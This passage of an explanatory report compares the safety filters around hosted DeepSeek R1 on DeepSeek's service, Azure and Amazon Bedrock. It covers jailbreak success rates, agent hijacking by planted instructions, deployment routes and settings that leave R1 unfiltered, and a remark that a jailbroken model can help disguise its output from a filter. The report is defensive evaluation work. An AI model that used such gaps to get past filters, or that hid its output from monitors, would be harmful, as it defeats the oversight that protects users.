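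DeepSeek links R1's low HarmBench score to copyright, and gives the example of a request for the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World". This can explain only part of it. Copyright requests make up 100 of the 400 text requests, so if DeepSeek used that set, they can account for at most 25 of the 65 percentage points that R1 lost with its trace visible. The other 40 points must come from the remaining 300 requests, and R1 would have failed at least 53% of those:

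$$\frac{65-25}{75}\approx 53\%$$

With the reasoning trace hidden, the same calculation gives at least 23%. Lyrics may therefore account for more than half of the unsafe final answers, but they cannot account for most of the unsafe responses when the trace is included.

The filter's success on these requests is also surprising. Its final score of 96.3% means that about 15 of the 400 responses were unsafe. If R1 wrote out the protected text every time, the filter must have withdrawn at least 85 of the 100 responses to these requests, although none of V3's eleven standards mentions copyright. The closest is the general instruction to comply with local laws. A list of safety terms would also be unlikely to match a simple request for lyrics, so R1 may have complied with fewer of these requests than DeepSeek's explanation suggests.

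R1 averaged 95.0% across six public benchmarks with the filter and 85.9% without it. The difference comes entirely from HarmBench, because DeepSeek used the same scores for the other five benchmarks in both averages. It took four of those five scores from HELM, an outside leaderboard, in April 2025.

### Fifty languages

DeepSeek's filter raised R1's safety score from 74.2% to 85.9% in a test covering 50 languages, although its keyword list ought to work poorly in languages it was not designed for. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 88.3% and GPT-4o 75.2%. To test safety beyond Chinese and English, DeepSeek's team translated its questions using a language model with human help, producing 9,330 questions. The team gave five points for a safe answer, four for a rejection and none for an unsafe answer, then converted the total to a percentage.

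The bilingual results make a useful comparison once they are on the same scale, where a rejection is worth 80% of a safe answer:

$$69.2+0.8\times 5.6\approx 73.7 \qquad 64.2+0.8\times 27.3\approx 86.0$$

On average, the filter helped about as much across 50 languages as it did in Chinese and English. Either the keyword list covers many languages or the system translates queries before matching them, but DeepSeek doesn't describe doing either.

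The scoring scale rewards filtering. A service that refused everything would score 80%, higher than R1 without its filter. Replacing an unsafe response with a refusal gains four points, and replacing a safe answer loses one. The filter therefore raises the score if more than one in five of the responses it replaces are unsafe.

The filter's benefit ranged from 6.1 percentage points in Khmer to 17.7 in Bengali. With the filter on, R1 did worst in Somali, at 75.9%. V3 on its own also had its lowest score in Somali (50.4%), so the reviewer may be weak in that language. The results for individual languages are uncertain because DeepSeek translated only a sample of the questions into the less common languages.

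### How far to trust the numbers

DeepSeek built the filter, wrote the questions and ran the tests. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team added details about safety in response to peer reviewers' comments. But reviewers normally judge a paper's account of its experiments without repeating them. A later published critique, described in *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, still lists "limited safety evaluations" among the study's faults.

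Outsiders would struggle to repeat the evaluation because the safety report includes V3's full review prompt but not the keyword list, the full set of questions or the judge's instructions. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek no credit for publishing risk evaluations when it released the model, for providing the means to reproduce them, or for naming outside evaluators. CRFM's comment that the company provides no information on risk evaluations is too harsh given the supplement, though the supplement came eight months after the release.

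Using GPT-4o as the judge adds a smaller uncertainty. In a sample DeepSeek checked, more than 95% of GPT-4o's verdicts matched human ones. An error rate approaching 5% could not explain the fall in unsafe jailbreak responses from 85.9% to 4.3%, but it would be large relative to the 4.3% that remained, or to the five-point fall in safe answers to plain questions. Some of those lost answers may have been harmful ones that V3 flagged and GPT-4o missed. Others may have been harmless but against DeepSeek's broader standards, such as a stock market forecast.

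The figures for R1 without its filter are easier to believe than those with it. A developer has little reason to exaggerate how often its model gives unsafe answers, and US government testers later reported a similar rate, 94%, for the updated R1 under a common jailbreak. The filtered results make DeepSeek's service look good, and they have had no comparable outside check.

### DeepSeek's advice to other hosts

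DeepSeek recommends in its Nature supplement that developers who offer R1 as a service add a similar risk control system, and suggests adapting the safety standards to their own needs. A host outside China would probably change the standard on local policies first. It would also need its own keyword list and a model to review the flagged exchanges. V3 is available to download, but it is as large as R1, so running both takes a lot of hardware even if V3 reads only those exchanges.

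A host could also change when the review happens. DeepSeek's system reviews a response after the user may have begun reading it. Holding the response until the review ends would keep users from reading unreviewed text, but they would wait longer on every flagged question. The host can decide because R1's MIT licence does not require any filter.

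## Microsoft Azure: a review before listing and a filter on by default

Microsoft listed R1 on 29 January 2025 with a filter in place, more than seven months before DeepSeek's paper advised other hosts to add one. The filter comes from Azure AI Content Safety, a service Microsoft also runs on the other text models it hosts. Microsoft said it had also tested R1 before listing it, but it has published far less about those tests than about the filter.

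### A review without results

Microsoft wrote in its launch post, *DeepSeek R1 is now available*, that R1 had undergone "rigorous red teaming and safety evaluations". Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Microsoft also mentioned automated assessments of the model's behaviour and "extensive security reviews". It gave no scores, description of the tests or standard that R1 had to meet. A week later Microsoft repeated the claim in a post about its security products, again without results.

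The nine days between R1's release and the listing were long enough for a basic safety test like Cisco's, which cost less than $50. Microsoft's testers evidently found a problem at some point, because by June 2026 the model's catalogue page carried a warning that "Microsoft and external researchers" had found R1 "less aligned than other models". Microsoft wrote that R1 seemed to have had less safety training, that it was more likely to produce harmful content, and that it scored lower on safety and jailbreak benchmarks. The launch post has no such warning, and it is unclear when Microsoft added it to the catalogue page, which it last updated in December 2025.

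The same page lists 21 scores for R1's knowledge, coding, mathematics and Chinese, all from DeepSeek. The "Safety evaluations" section contains only a note that the provider, DeepSeek, has not supplied the information, though Microsoft could have added its own findings. Microsoft's page for the later update, *DeepSeek-R1-0528*, gives a "quality index" of 0.87 but no equivalent number for safety.

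Microsoft did publish safety figures for the original R1, as a baseline for its retrained version, MAI-DS-R1. Microsoft found that 44.1% of R1's final answers to 320 HarmBench requests contained the harmful content asked for. DeepSeek's figure for the unfiltered model, with the reasoning trace hidden, works out at 42.0%, so Microsoft probably ran its test without a filter too. Microsoft does not say whether this test was part of the January review.

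### What the review changed

Microsoft accepted R1 and eventually warned customers about it, but there is no sign that the review led to a stricter filter. Microsoft's 2026 documentation gives one set of default thresholds for all text models, so R1 gets the same filter as models with better safety scores.

The same filter can leave very different amounts of harm, depending on the model behind it. Suppose a filter catches 90% of unsafe responses (a made-up figure). R1 gave harmful answers to about 44% of Microsoft's HarmBench requests, so the share that would still reach the user is

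$$0.44\times(1-0.90)\approx 4.4\%$$

If a model gave harmful answers to 10% of the requests, a filter that caught 90% of those answers would reduce the rate to 1%. To bring R1 down to the same rate, the filter would have to catch nearly 98% of its harmful answers.

Microsoft was more open when it added the R1-0528 update in June 2025. Moneypenny wrote in the announcement that researchers had found that it scored lower than other models on safety and jailbreak benchmarks, "though in line with DeepSeek-R1". The announcement describes a more modest review than the January post did, with assessments of the model's behaviour and automated security reviews but no mention of red teaming. Microsoft listed the model despite its low scores, and Moneypenny reported fourfold growth in deployments compared with R1 in less than 36 hours.

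Moneypenny advised customers to use the filter and run their own evaluations on their live applications. This is sensible because a customer's instructions, documents and filter settings all affect what its users see. But customers have to start from scratch when Microsoft keeps its own results private. Microsoft gives the same advice for every model in its catalogue, including those it has not evaluated. It says it has evaluated the models that Azure sells directly, which included R1, but not open models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, or from the hosting company Fireworks AI.

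### Did Microsoft alter the R1 it sold?

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, seemed to describe a further safeguard at a US Senate hearing on 8 May 2025. Senator Jacky Rosen asked how the United States should approach AI models from adversarial countries. According to the transcript in Tech Policy Press's *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness*, Smith answered that because R1 was open source, Microsoft had been able to "go in it, analyze it and change the code in the model" and so "remove the harmful side effects".

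Some of the press took this to mean that Microsoft had modified the version of R1 on Azure. People Matters' *Microsoft employees are banned from using DeepSeek* reported that the company's engineers had "actively modified" the model and that Microsoft had disclosed no technical details.

Smith was more likely talking about MAI-DS-R1, which Microsoft had released three weeks earlier and which Azure lists separately. On the catalogue page for the ordinary R1, Microsoft describes DeepSeek's training and repeats DeepSeek's scores, but mentions no changes of its own. The warning that R1 is "less aligned" would make little sense if Microsoft had already retrained it to be safer. A month after the hearing, Moneypenny still treated R1's safety scores as low.

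It is also unclear which "side effects" Smith meant. He had just said that Microsoft bans its employees from using the DeepSeek app because of data going to China and content that people would associate with Chinese propaganda. He may have been thinking of political censorship at least as much as weapons or malware, so his remark is poor evidence that anyone made the standard R1 on Azure refuse harmful requests more often.

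### One request through Azure AI Content Safety

Suppose a company builds a chat assistant on Azure's hosted R1, and a user types a question. Azure checks the question, R1 writes a response, and Azure checks that too. DeepSeek's own filter, by contrast, acts only after R1 has responded, and only if the question contains a listed keyword. Microsoft uses neural networks trained to classify text, so a harmful request does not have to contain any particular word. (By August 2026 the product page for the service had the name *Foundry Safety*.)

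The main classifiers look for four kinds of content: hate and unfairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm. They give the text one of four severity levels for each. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* defines the levels roughly as follows:

- **Safe:** sensitive terms in journalistic, scientific, medical or similar professional use.
- **Low:** prejudiced or opinionated views, stereotypes, fiction and mild depictions of harm.
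- **Medium:** insulting or intimidating language towards particular groups, and depictions of people seeking or carrying out harmful instructions.
- **High:** explicit and severe harmful instructions, or the promotion of extreme harm.

By default, Azure blocks only text at the medium and high levels. Much of this scale is about tone and attitude, so it works better for hate speech than for a calm technical explanation of something dangerous.

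Azure also offers several checks that have no severity scale. Microsoft's *Configure content filters* gives their default settings:

| Check | Text it applies to | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts | Prompt | On |
| Malicious instructions hidden in documents | Prompt | Off |
| Known text, such as song lyrics and articles | Response | On |
| Known source code | Response | On |
| Personal information | Response | Off |
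| Claims not grounded in the customer's source material | Response | Off |

The jailbreak check also looks for attempts to make a model break the rules in its system prompt. But it is of limited use against R1's more basic weakness. Without a filter, R1 gave unsafe responses to a quarter of DeepSeek's plain questions. These questions contain no jailbreak to detect, so the filter has to rely on its four content categories instead.

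If Azure blocks the user's question, the company's software receives HTTP error 400, the standard web code for a bad request. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* leaves the next step to the company, so the user may see an apology or a raw error message. The company still pays for the check and the call to the model.

If the company waits for the whole response and Azure blocks it, Azure normally returns only a label, "content_filter", giving the reason. In rare cases, part of a long response may still come through. Many chat products instead stream the response, showing each part as soon as it is ready. Azure then stops when it detects something over the threshold, and the user keeps the text already shown. That may be a lot, because R1's reasoning can run to thousands of tokens.

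If the filter is down or takes too long, Azure still delivers the response, unfiltered and with the normal success code. The only sign is an error message in a part of the reply that the user never sees. Microsoft advises developers to have their software check for this message, but does not say how often the problem occurs. A more cautious design would withhold the response until the filter was working again, though this would cause more outages for harmless users.

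When Azure blocks a jailbreak attempt, it can send an alert to Microsoft Defender for Cloud, a security product that customers use to monitor their systems. According to Microsoft, the customer's security staff can then see the suspicious prompt, the IP address it came from and the model deployment involved. These alerts could be very useful against an automated search like Cisco's, which may send many failed prompts before one succeeds, but someone still has to read them and block the attacker.

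### Harms outside the default categories

The filter's four main categories (violence, hatred, sex and self-harm) don't cover some of the areas where R1 is least safe. Instructions for a weapon count as violence, but a phishing email or malware may fit none of the categories. In FAR.AI's tests, R1 stood out most on non-violent crimes like these. AppSOC, a security vendor, found that R1 failed 93.8% of its malware tests with Azure's filters on and 96.7% with them off.

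Customers can fill some of these gaps themselves by blocking specific words or by training their own category on examples of the content they want to stop. Customers who already know that the default filter has no category for cybercrime are the most likely to do this.

The US government's testers also found that agents built on R1 were much easier to hijack, through instructions planted in their data, than agents built on American models. Azure has a filter for this kind of attack, which Microsoft calls an "indirect attack", but it is off by default and works only if the developer marks which parts of the prompt are documents. A company that built an email assistant on R1 with the default settings would therefore get no protection from this filter against a malicious email.

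Azure has a separate check for known text, including song lyrics. It should stop many of R1's responses to HarmBench's copyright requests, because it looks for matches with existing works and does not have to assess whether a response is dangerous. If R1 gets a good overall HarmBench score on Azure, blocked lyrics could be a large part of the reason.

### Who can switch the filter off

The company can change these settings, but people using its assistant cannot. For the hosted version of R1, which Microsoft calls a "serverless API deployment", Microsoft's guidance describes how the company can disable content filtering, either when it first deploys the model or later with a switch on the deployment's details page. Based on this guidance, neither method appears to require Microsoft's approval.

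R1 customers can probably turn the filter off without asking Microsoft. *Configure content filters* seems to contradict this, because it requires Microsoft's approval to turn the filters partly or fully off. Only "managed customers" can apply, and new customers cannot currently get that status. But a footnote links the approval rule to Azure OpenAI models, meaning OpenAI's models on Microsoft's service. Microsoft also advertised "opt-out options" at launch, which fits this reading.

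Customers would have plenty of freedom even if the approval rule did cover R1. Any customer can set the filter to block only high-severity content and turn off the jailbreak check. A developer can also override the deployment's filter configuration with a different one for a single request. Customers can also make the filter stricter by blocking low-severity text. Given how often the unfiltered R1 produces harmful content, this may be worth the extra false alarms for some customers, such as a company whose users include children.

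### Ways of running R1 that miss the filter

R1 may run on Azure without a content filter. Microsoft says its filtering system applies to all models that Azure sells directly, except audio models. But according to its guidance for hosted deployments, filtering is not enabled if the customer reaches the model through anything other than the Model Inference API, Microsoft's standard interface for sending requests. The customer then has to add Azure AI Content Safety separately. These statements are hard to reconcile, so customers would be wise to test the connection they use.

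A company can also download the weights of R1, or of its smaller "distilled" versions such as the 70-billion-parameter one, and run them on machines it rents from Azure. It then has the model alone, and Microsoft supplies only the hardware. At launch, Microsoft said customers would also be able to run the distilled versions on their own Copilot+ PCs, a line of Windows computers built for AI. Requests processed entirely on the PC do not pass through the filter on Azure's endpoint.

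### The warning about the reasoning trace

In June 2026, Microsoft still warned customers on its catalogue page for R1, *DeepSeek-R1*, that the reasoning trace "may contain more harmful content than the model's final response". It added that they may want to hide the trace in a live product.

Microsoft's HarmBench figures support this warning for some kinds of request. When requests concerned chemical or biological threats, half of R1's traces contained harmful content, compared with 36% of its final answers. Across all 320 requests, harmful content was more common in answers (44.1%) than in traces (39.4%), because R1 reproduced copyrighted text far more often in its answers. Hiding the trace is therefore most useful where a leak would do the most damage, but it does not remove harmful content from the answer.

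Microsoft's filter documentation refers to the model's output as a "completion" and does not treat the trace separately. R1's trace is part of its output, so the classifiers presumably check it. If they do, Azure could block a response because of its trace even when the final answer is a refusal. When responses are streamed, the trace comes first, so a user who can see it may read harmful reasoning before R1 begins to refuse.

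### R1's status on Azure in late 2026

R1 is probably no longer available in Azure's own catalogue. A schedule from June 2026 gave 13 July as the retirement date for R1-0528 and 13 August for the original R1. Microsoft had already labeled both "Legacy", its term for models it intends to withdraw. Once a model is retired, Microsoft blocks new deployments, and requests to existing ones return an error.

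The schedule lists no replacement for either version of R1, although it directs users of two older DeepSeek general models to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Microsoft was still adding new DeepSeek models in August 2026, including *DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*.

A company that wants to keep using R1 can move it to its own servers or another host, but it would have to connect Azure AI Content Safety to the new system itself or find another filter.

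## Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and what other hosts supplied

Unlike Azure, Amazon Web Services (AWS) ran R1 without a content filter unless a customer added one. AWS recommended its own filter, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, from the start, and charges for it separately.

### Four ways to run R1

When AWS first offered R1, in January 2025, customers had to rent a machine to run it. They could deploy the full model from Bedrock Marketplace or from SageMaker JumpStart, a similar catalogue in Amazon's machine-learning service. In *DeepSeek-R1 model now available in Amazon Bedrock Marketplace and Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*, AWS gave the requirement as at least 800 GB of graphics memory and used a machine with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Customers who wanted a smaller model could use Custom Model Import to upload one of the distilled versions built on Llama.

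With the serverless version of 10 March, customers no longer had to rent a machine. They requested access on the Bedrock console and could then send questions. AWS said at the time that thousands of customers had already deployed DeepSeek's models on Bedrock, but did not say how many used a guardrail.

| Route | What the customer gets | Content filter without further action | How to add Bedrock Guardrails |
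|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Marketplace | Full R1 on a rented machine | None | Separate calls; AWS also describes attaching one |
| SageMaker JumpStart | Full R1 on a rented machine | None | Separate calls |
| Custom Model Import | A distilled version, from uploaded files | None | Attach one to each request |
| Serverless endpoint | Full R1 on Amazon's machines | None | Attach one to each request, or make separate calls |

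AWS's instructions strongly suggest that R1 runs unfiltered by default, though AWS doesn't say so outright. *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* says the service checks prompts and responses "if a guardrail is used". According to the serverless launch post, customers enable the service by creating a guardrail and choosing its filters. Both of the post's sample programs call R1 without a guardrail.

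The sample code in the January post included a guardrail, but also gave R1 the system prompt "You are an AI assistant. Do as the user asks." A developer who copied the code without the guardrail would have had no filter and a system prompt that, if anything, encouraged R1 to comply.

AWS's advice has changed little since January 2025, when it recommended guardrails because R1 was "an emerging model". Its March notice, *DeepSeek-R1 is available fully-managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025), "highly" recommended them, and by August 2026 its *DeepSeek in Amazon Bedrock* extended the recommendation to all DeepSeek models. A developer can easily overlook this advice because R1 works without a guardrail.

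### What Bedrock does without a guardrail

AWS may still monitor how customers use R1. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automatic classifiers that label harmful content in prompts and responses by type of harm and level of confidence. AWS looks for recurring patterns in these labels. If it suspects a violation, it may email the account holder for an explanation, and may suspend the account if the holder doesn't reply or comply.

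This doesn't stop a harmful response from reaching the user. The only content AWS describes blocking in this way is apparent child abuse material in images, and R1 works only with text. AWS says only that it "may" run the classifiers on other companies' models. When it does, the email goes to the company that rents R1, which then has to find out which of its users caused the problem.

A newer version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets stricter rules for some models. AWS keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days to look for abuse, except for some eligible customers. For most OpenAI models, it keeps the traffic its classifiers flag. It exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and lists no special rule for DeepSeek's. One likely reason is that an attacker can download an open model and avoid AWS altogether.

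AWS also writes on its security blog that models on Bedrock are "inherently designed with safety mechanisms to prevent harmful outputs". That description is generous to R1, given its brief harmlessness training and its results in tests without a filter.

### The parts of a guardrail

A guardrail can contain a single filter or several, and the customer chooses which. The content filters are the closest equivalent to Azure's. They cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct and "prompt attacks", a category that includes jailbreaks. For each category, a classifier rates its confidence that the text is harmful as none, low, medium or high. The customer then sets a strength, which determines how confident the classifier must be before the filter blocks something. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives the rules:

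| Filter strength | Confidence levels it blocks | Confidence levels it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | No filtering | All |
| Low | High | Medium, low, none |
| Medium | High, medium | Low, none |
| High | High, medium, low | None |

Azure's settings look similar, but Azure rates how severe content is, while Amazon rates how likely it is to be harmful. Amazon's filter therefore blocks a mild insult even at low strength if the classifier recognises it with high confidence. At medium strength, it could let through a calm explanation of how to make a weapon if the classifier is unsure. Raising the strength catches more of these doubtful cases but also causes more false alarms.

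The misconduct category may help with fraud and cybercrime, which Azure's four main categories don't clearly cover and where FAR.AI found R1 especially weak. AWS sells the filters in two tiers, and in the higher one, Standard, they also check comments, variable names and text strings in code. This should catch harmful language hidden in a program, but AWS doesn't claim that the filters can recognise malware by what it does.

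Customers can set different filter strengths for prompts and responses. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* also lists two actions they can choose between, "Block" and "Detect (no action)". Customers can use detection alone to measure false alarms on real traffic, then switch to blocking.

Denied topics let customers describe subjects for the guardrail to block. In an example from AWS's *Use the ApplyGuardrail API in your application* (2026), a company has banned "Fiduciary Advice", and the guardrail blocks a question about investing for retirement. A company could add malware or phishing in the same way, but only if it anticipates the need to block them.

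Word filters are simpler and block exact words or phrases that the customer lists. AWS also supplies a ready-made list of profanity. In its R1 launch post, AWS used the word "politics" as an example. Such a filter is predictable, but it would block a harmless question about politics in ancient Rome and miss a political question that doesn't use the word.

Another filter detects personal information such as addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers. It can block the text or mask the details, for instance by replacing a person's name with a placeholder. Customers can also write patterns to detect details specific to their business, such as account numbers.

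The last two kinds of check concern accuracy. A contextual grounding check scores a response on how well it matches the customer's source material and how relevant it is to the question, and blocks it if either score falls below a threshold. Automated Reasoning checks compare a response with a set of logical rules. Neither is much use against the harmful answers that R1 gave in outside tests, because a harmful answer can still be accurate and relevant.

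AWS automatically updates the models behind these filters, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*. Customers get the improvements, but a guardrail may behave differently from when they tested it. AWS recommends that they keep testing.

### A request with the guardrail attached

Suppose a company builds a chat assistant on the serverless R1. It creates a guardrail, and its software includes the guardrail's identifier and version in each request to the model. A question then goes through these steps:

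1. Bedrock checks the user's text against all the filters in the guardrail at the same time.
2. If a filter blocks the text, Bedrock returns a message that the company wrote in advance, and the user gets nothing from R1.
3. If the text passes, R1 writes a response and Bedrock checks it, except for "reasoning content blocks".
4. Bedrock replaces an unacceptable response with the company's message, or masks personal details in it. It passes on an acceptable response unchanged.

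The company pays only for the guardrail check if Bedrock blocks the question. If Bedrock blocks the response, the company pays for both checks and for everything R1 wrote. Blocking the question can therefore save a lot of money, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens per answer.

According to AWS's *Use cases for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, developers put the guardrail's identifier in the header or body of each model request, or set it once when they create an agent. If a developer forgets it, R1 answers without a filter, so a company with dozens of teams would have to check every program that calls the model.

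AWS released a remedy in April 2026, thirteen months after the serverless launch, and described it in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*. A company can enforce a guardrail on every Bedrock model call in an account or across the organisation, or only on calls to certain models, such as DeepSeek's. Individual teams cannot change the guardrail. AWS warns that if an administrator enters an invalid identifier, the safeguards won't apply and the models won't work, so someone would probably notice the mistake quickly.

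This makes a guardrail harder to forget, but the company still has to turn the feature on and choose how much of each prompt to check. The "Comprehensive" setting checks everything, while "Selective" relies on developers to mark the parts that need checking. AWS suggests that some applications may want to check only the user's text, not search results, system instructions or earlier messages.

Leaving search results out of the guardrail check is risky for an agent, because it would let through planted instructions like those in the US government's hijacking tests. Leaving out earlier messages could also hide a harmful request spread over several turns.

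### The same request with ApplyGuardrail

ApplyGuardrail is a separate call that checks text without involving a model. At launch it was the only way to use Bedrock Guardrails with the Marketplace version of R1, according to an AWS blog post quoted by The Stack. But AWS's *Protect your DeepSeek model deployments with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* presents an attached guardrail as suitable for Marketplace models too, though AWS may have added this after the launch. That post's worked example uses an imported 8-billion-parameter distilled version, so a Marketplace customer should test an attached guardrail before relying on it.

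With ApplyGuardrail, the company's own software has to manage the checks:

1. It sends the user's text to the guardrail, marked "INPUT", and waits for the verdict.
2. If the guardrail has not intervened, it sends the text to R1.
3. It sends R1's response to the guardrail, marked "OUTPUT".
4. It shows the response to the user only if the guardrail has not intervened.

Bedrock returns a verdict each time, but the developer's software has to act on it, so a programming mistake could let a harmful response through even when the guardrail has correctly flagged it. The reply also includes the number of characters the guardrail checked and the total, which can help a developer find text that was not checked.

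A company that filters only the input leaves R1's responses unchecked. If a jailbreak gets past the filter, the only remaining protection is R1's own refusals, which are weak. R1 may also give harmful details in response to a question that looked harmless, or reveal personal information that was not in the question.

A company that checks only R1's responses lets every harmful request reach the model and pays for every response. It also loses the filter for prompt attacks. An agent could send an email or run a program before it writes its final response, so the check may come too late. Mazeika and colleagues warned that a jailbroken model can also help disguise its output from the filter.

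A calculation with made-up catch rates shows how much the second check could add. Suppose a company faces the jailbreak prompts from DeepSeek's test, 85.9% of which drew unsafe responses from the unfiltered R1, and each check stops 80% of those cases. With one check, the share of prompts that still produce an unsafe response is

$$0.859\times(1-0.80)\approx 17\%$$

With both, if the checks fail independently, it is

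$$0.859\times(1-0.80)^2\approx 3.4\%$$

The two checks are unlikely to fail independently because they use the same guardrail. A subject that it handles badly in a question may also get past it in the answer. The real share would then lie between the two figures.

Developers can call ApplyGuardrail at any point in their software. For example, they could check a document before R1 reads it, which might catch some planted instructions. The call also works with models outside AWS, so a company that moves R1 from Azure to its own servers could still use a cloud filter. However, it would have to send its users' text to AWS and wait for each check.

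### A test on Bedrock's R1

The security company Protect AI tested the serverless R1 with and without a guardrail and reported the results in *Building Robust LLM Guardrails for DeepSeek-R1 in Amazon Bedrock* (2025). It first attacked the model without a guardrail, using its own automated product, Recon. It counted 560 successful attacks, including 224 jailbreaks, and rated 105 of the 560 as critical. Protect AI doesn't give the total number of attempts, so readers can't calculate a success rate.

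Protect AI then gave examples of the critical attacks to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to five from each category, and asked it to analyse how they worked. The company used the analysis to build a guardrail with denied topics, word lists, patterns, personal-data filters and grounding checks. It set the content filters to high strength. When it ran the 105 critical prompts against this guardrail, the result was

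$$\frac{90}{105}\approx 86\%$$

The guardrail blocked 90 prompts and let 15 through. Protect AI had designed it with examples from the same set of attacks, so new attacks would probably get through more often, and the same attacks might too if its settings were weaker. The result is little evidence about the other 455 successful attacks, for which Protect AI gives no similar count.

The test appears to have covered only prompts, so a check on R1's responses might have stopped some of the remaining 15. That could also explain why Protect AI claims elsewhere in the same post that its guardrails blocked 100% of critical threats, though the company doesn't explain the difference between 86% and 100%. In its second full scan, with the guardrail on, R1's overall risk score fell from "Medium" to "Low".

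It is also unclear how often the guardrail blocks harmless requests, because Protect AI found "a few" false positives but doesn't say how many such requests it tried. A guardrail with every content filter on high and a long list of forbidden words could block many legitimate questions. Protect AI sells both Recon and a filter of its own, so it had reasons to show that R1 was vulnerable and that the right product could fix it.

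### What the hosts checked and published

AWS describes a security review of R1 in which it scans the software packages that models run in for vulnerabilities and accepts model files only in the Safetensors format, which helps prevent them from running malicious code. In a separate article, AWS adds that Bedrock isolates these packages from the network so that customer data cannot leak out. These measures protect customers from a tampered model, but they don't stop R1 from giving harmful answers, such as explaining how to commit a crime.

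AWS left customers to test R1's behaviour themselves. The serverless launch post points them to Bedrock's evaluation tools, which can score a model automatically for accuracy, robustness and toxicity or send its answers to human reviewers. In *Protect DeepSeek model deployments with Protect AI and Amazon Bedrock*, Raina, Zhang and colleagues write that researchers had found "critical vulnerabilities" in R1, including jailbreaks, and stress that companies need to assess the model thoroughly before adopting it. Two of the four authors work for AWS and two for Protect AI, and they recommend Protect AI's products for these assessments.

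| Service | Filter on by default | Filter available | Review claimed | Safety results published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's official service | Yes | Built in | DeepSeek's own safety tests | Yes, with the filter on and off |
| Microsoft Azure | Yes, with an opt-out | Azure AI Content Safety | Red teaming and safety evaluations | None from the launch review; later figures for R1 as a baseline |
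| Amazon Bedrock | No | Bedrock Guardrails | Security scans of the model's software | None in the launch posts |

Unlike Microsoft, AWS didn't mention any safety tests of its own in its launch posts. This difference matters most for customers who accept the default settings, since those who follow the instructions may end up similarly safe on either service.

Some smaller hosts also offered R1. SambaNova, an American company that makes AI chips and runs open models on them, hosted the R1-0528 update until early 2026. Coby (2026) announced in *March 26*, a post on the company's forum, that SambaNova would remove the model around 31 March. Customers with SambaNova's equipment could still run it on their own systems. The announcement covers only availability, so it can't be used to compare SambaNova's safeguards with Azure's or Amazon's.

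### What Bedrock offers in late 2026

Azure, which unlike Bedrock filtered R1 by default, scheduled the model's retirement for 13 August 2026. Amazon's *DeepSeek-R1* page gives an end date of 30 March 2027. If both companies keep to their schedules, R1 will stay on Bedrock for more than seven months after Azure retires it.

New customers probably can no longer get R1 from Bedrock. AWS gives a model "Legacy" status for at least six months before withdrawing it, so R1 should have reached that stage by 30 September 2026. According to AWS's Chinese-language page on model lifecycles, *模型生命周期*, new customers cannot use a Legacy model, and existing customers may lose access if they don't use it for a long time.

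AWS has since added two newer DeepSeek models. *DeepSeek-V3.1 model now available fully managed in Amazon Bedrock* (2025) announced V3.1 in September 2025, in regions including London, Stockholm, Tokyo and Mumbai. The serverless R1 had been available only in the United States at its launch. V3.2 followed on 10 February 2026, with five open-weight models from other developers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). An undated list in AWS's *DeepSeek* includes both models and R1, but not the V4 models that Azure offers.

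Customers who switch to a newer model still have to add their own guardrail, and they may need to check that it works with their endpoint. For V3.2, AWS recommends the newer bedrock-mantle endpoint where possible, and lists its features separately from those of the older bedrock-runtime. AWS's instructions for attaching a guardrail refer to types of request that its sample programs send through bedrock-runtime. A company that changes endpoints should therefore test its guardrail with a few prompts that it ought to block.

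## What filters catch and miss in a reasoning model's output

Azure's and Amazon's content filters both rely on classifiers. A classifier reads a text and gives it a score for how harmful it seems, and the filter compares that score with a threshold:

$$\text{block } x \text{ if } s(x)\ge t$$

Here *x* is the text, *s*(*x*) is its score and *t* is the threshold. Azure scores severity and Amazon scores confidence, each on four levels, and the customer sets the threshold.

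A filter can let harmful text through (a false negative) or block harmless text (a false positive). Lowering the blocking threshold reduces false negatives but adds false positives, and raising it does the opposite. The host needs a better classifier to reduce both at once.

### Why most blocked requests can be harmless

A filter with a low error rate can still block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 requests, of which 500 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

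| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Harmless requests | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |

Only 18% of the 2,440 blocked requests are harmful. The 2% error rate applies to a group 199 times as large as the harmful one, so it produces more than four false positives for every correct block. If *h* is the share of requests that are harmful, the two kinds of block are equally common when

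$$0.90\,h=0.02\,(1-h)\quad\Rightarrow\quad h\approx 2.2\%$$

If harmful requests are rarer than that, most of the requests this filter blocks are harmless. A host may still accept this tradeoff, because a refused question usually delays a user by a minute, while a single harmful answer can do far more damage. But a customer can't judge the tradeoff from the catch rate alone.

### Three cloud platforms at their strictest settings

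The most useful comparison of cloud filters is Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, which covers three major platforms as they were before 10 March 2025. Unit 42 withheld the platforms' names, so readers can't tell which figures, if any, belong to Azure or Amazon. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells competing products. Palo Alto Networks has since bought Protect AI, which tested R1 on Bedrock.

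The researchers used the same unnamed language model on every platform and set every safety filter to its strictest level. They sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a public collection. All the jailbreaks had worked in earlier tests. The last two columns below show the measured rates applied to the invented traffic above.

| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Harmful requests caught, of 500 | Harmless requests blocked, of 99,500 |
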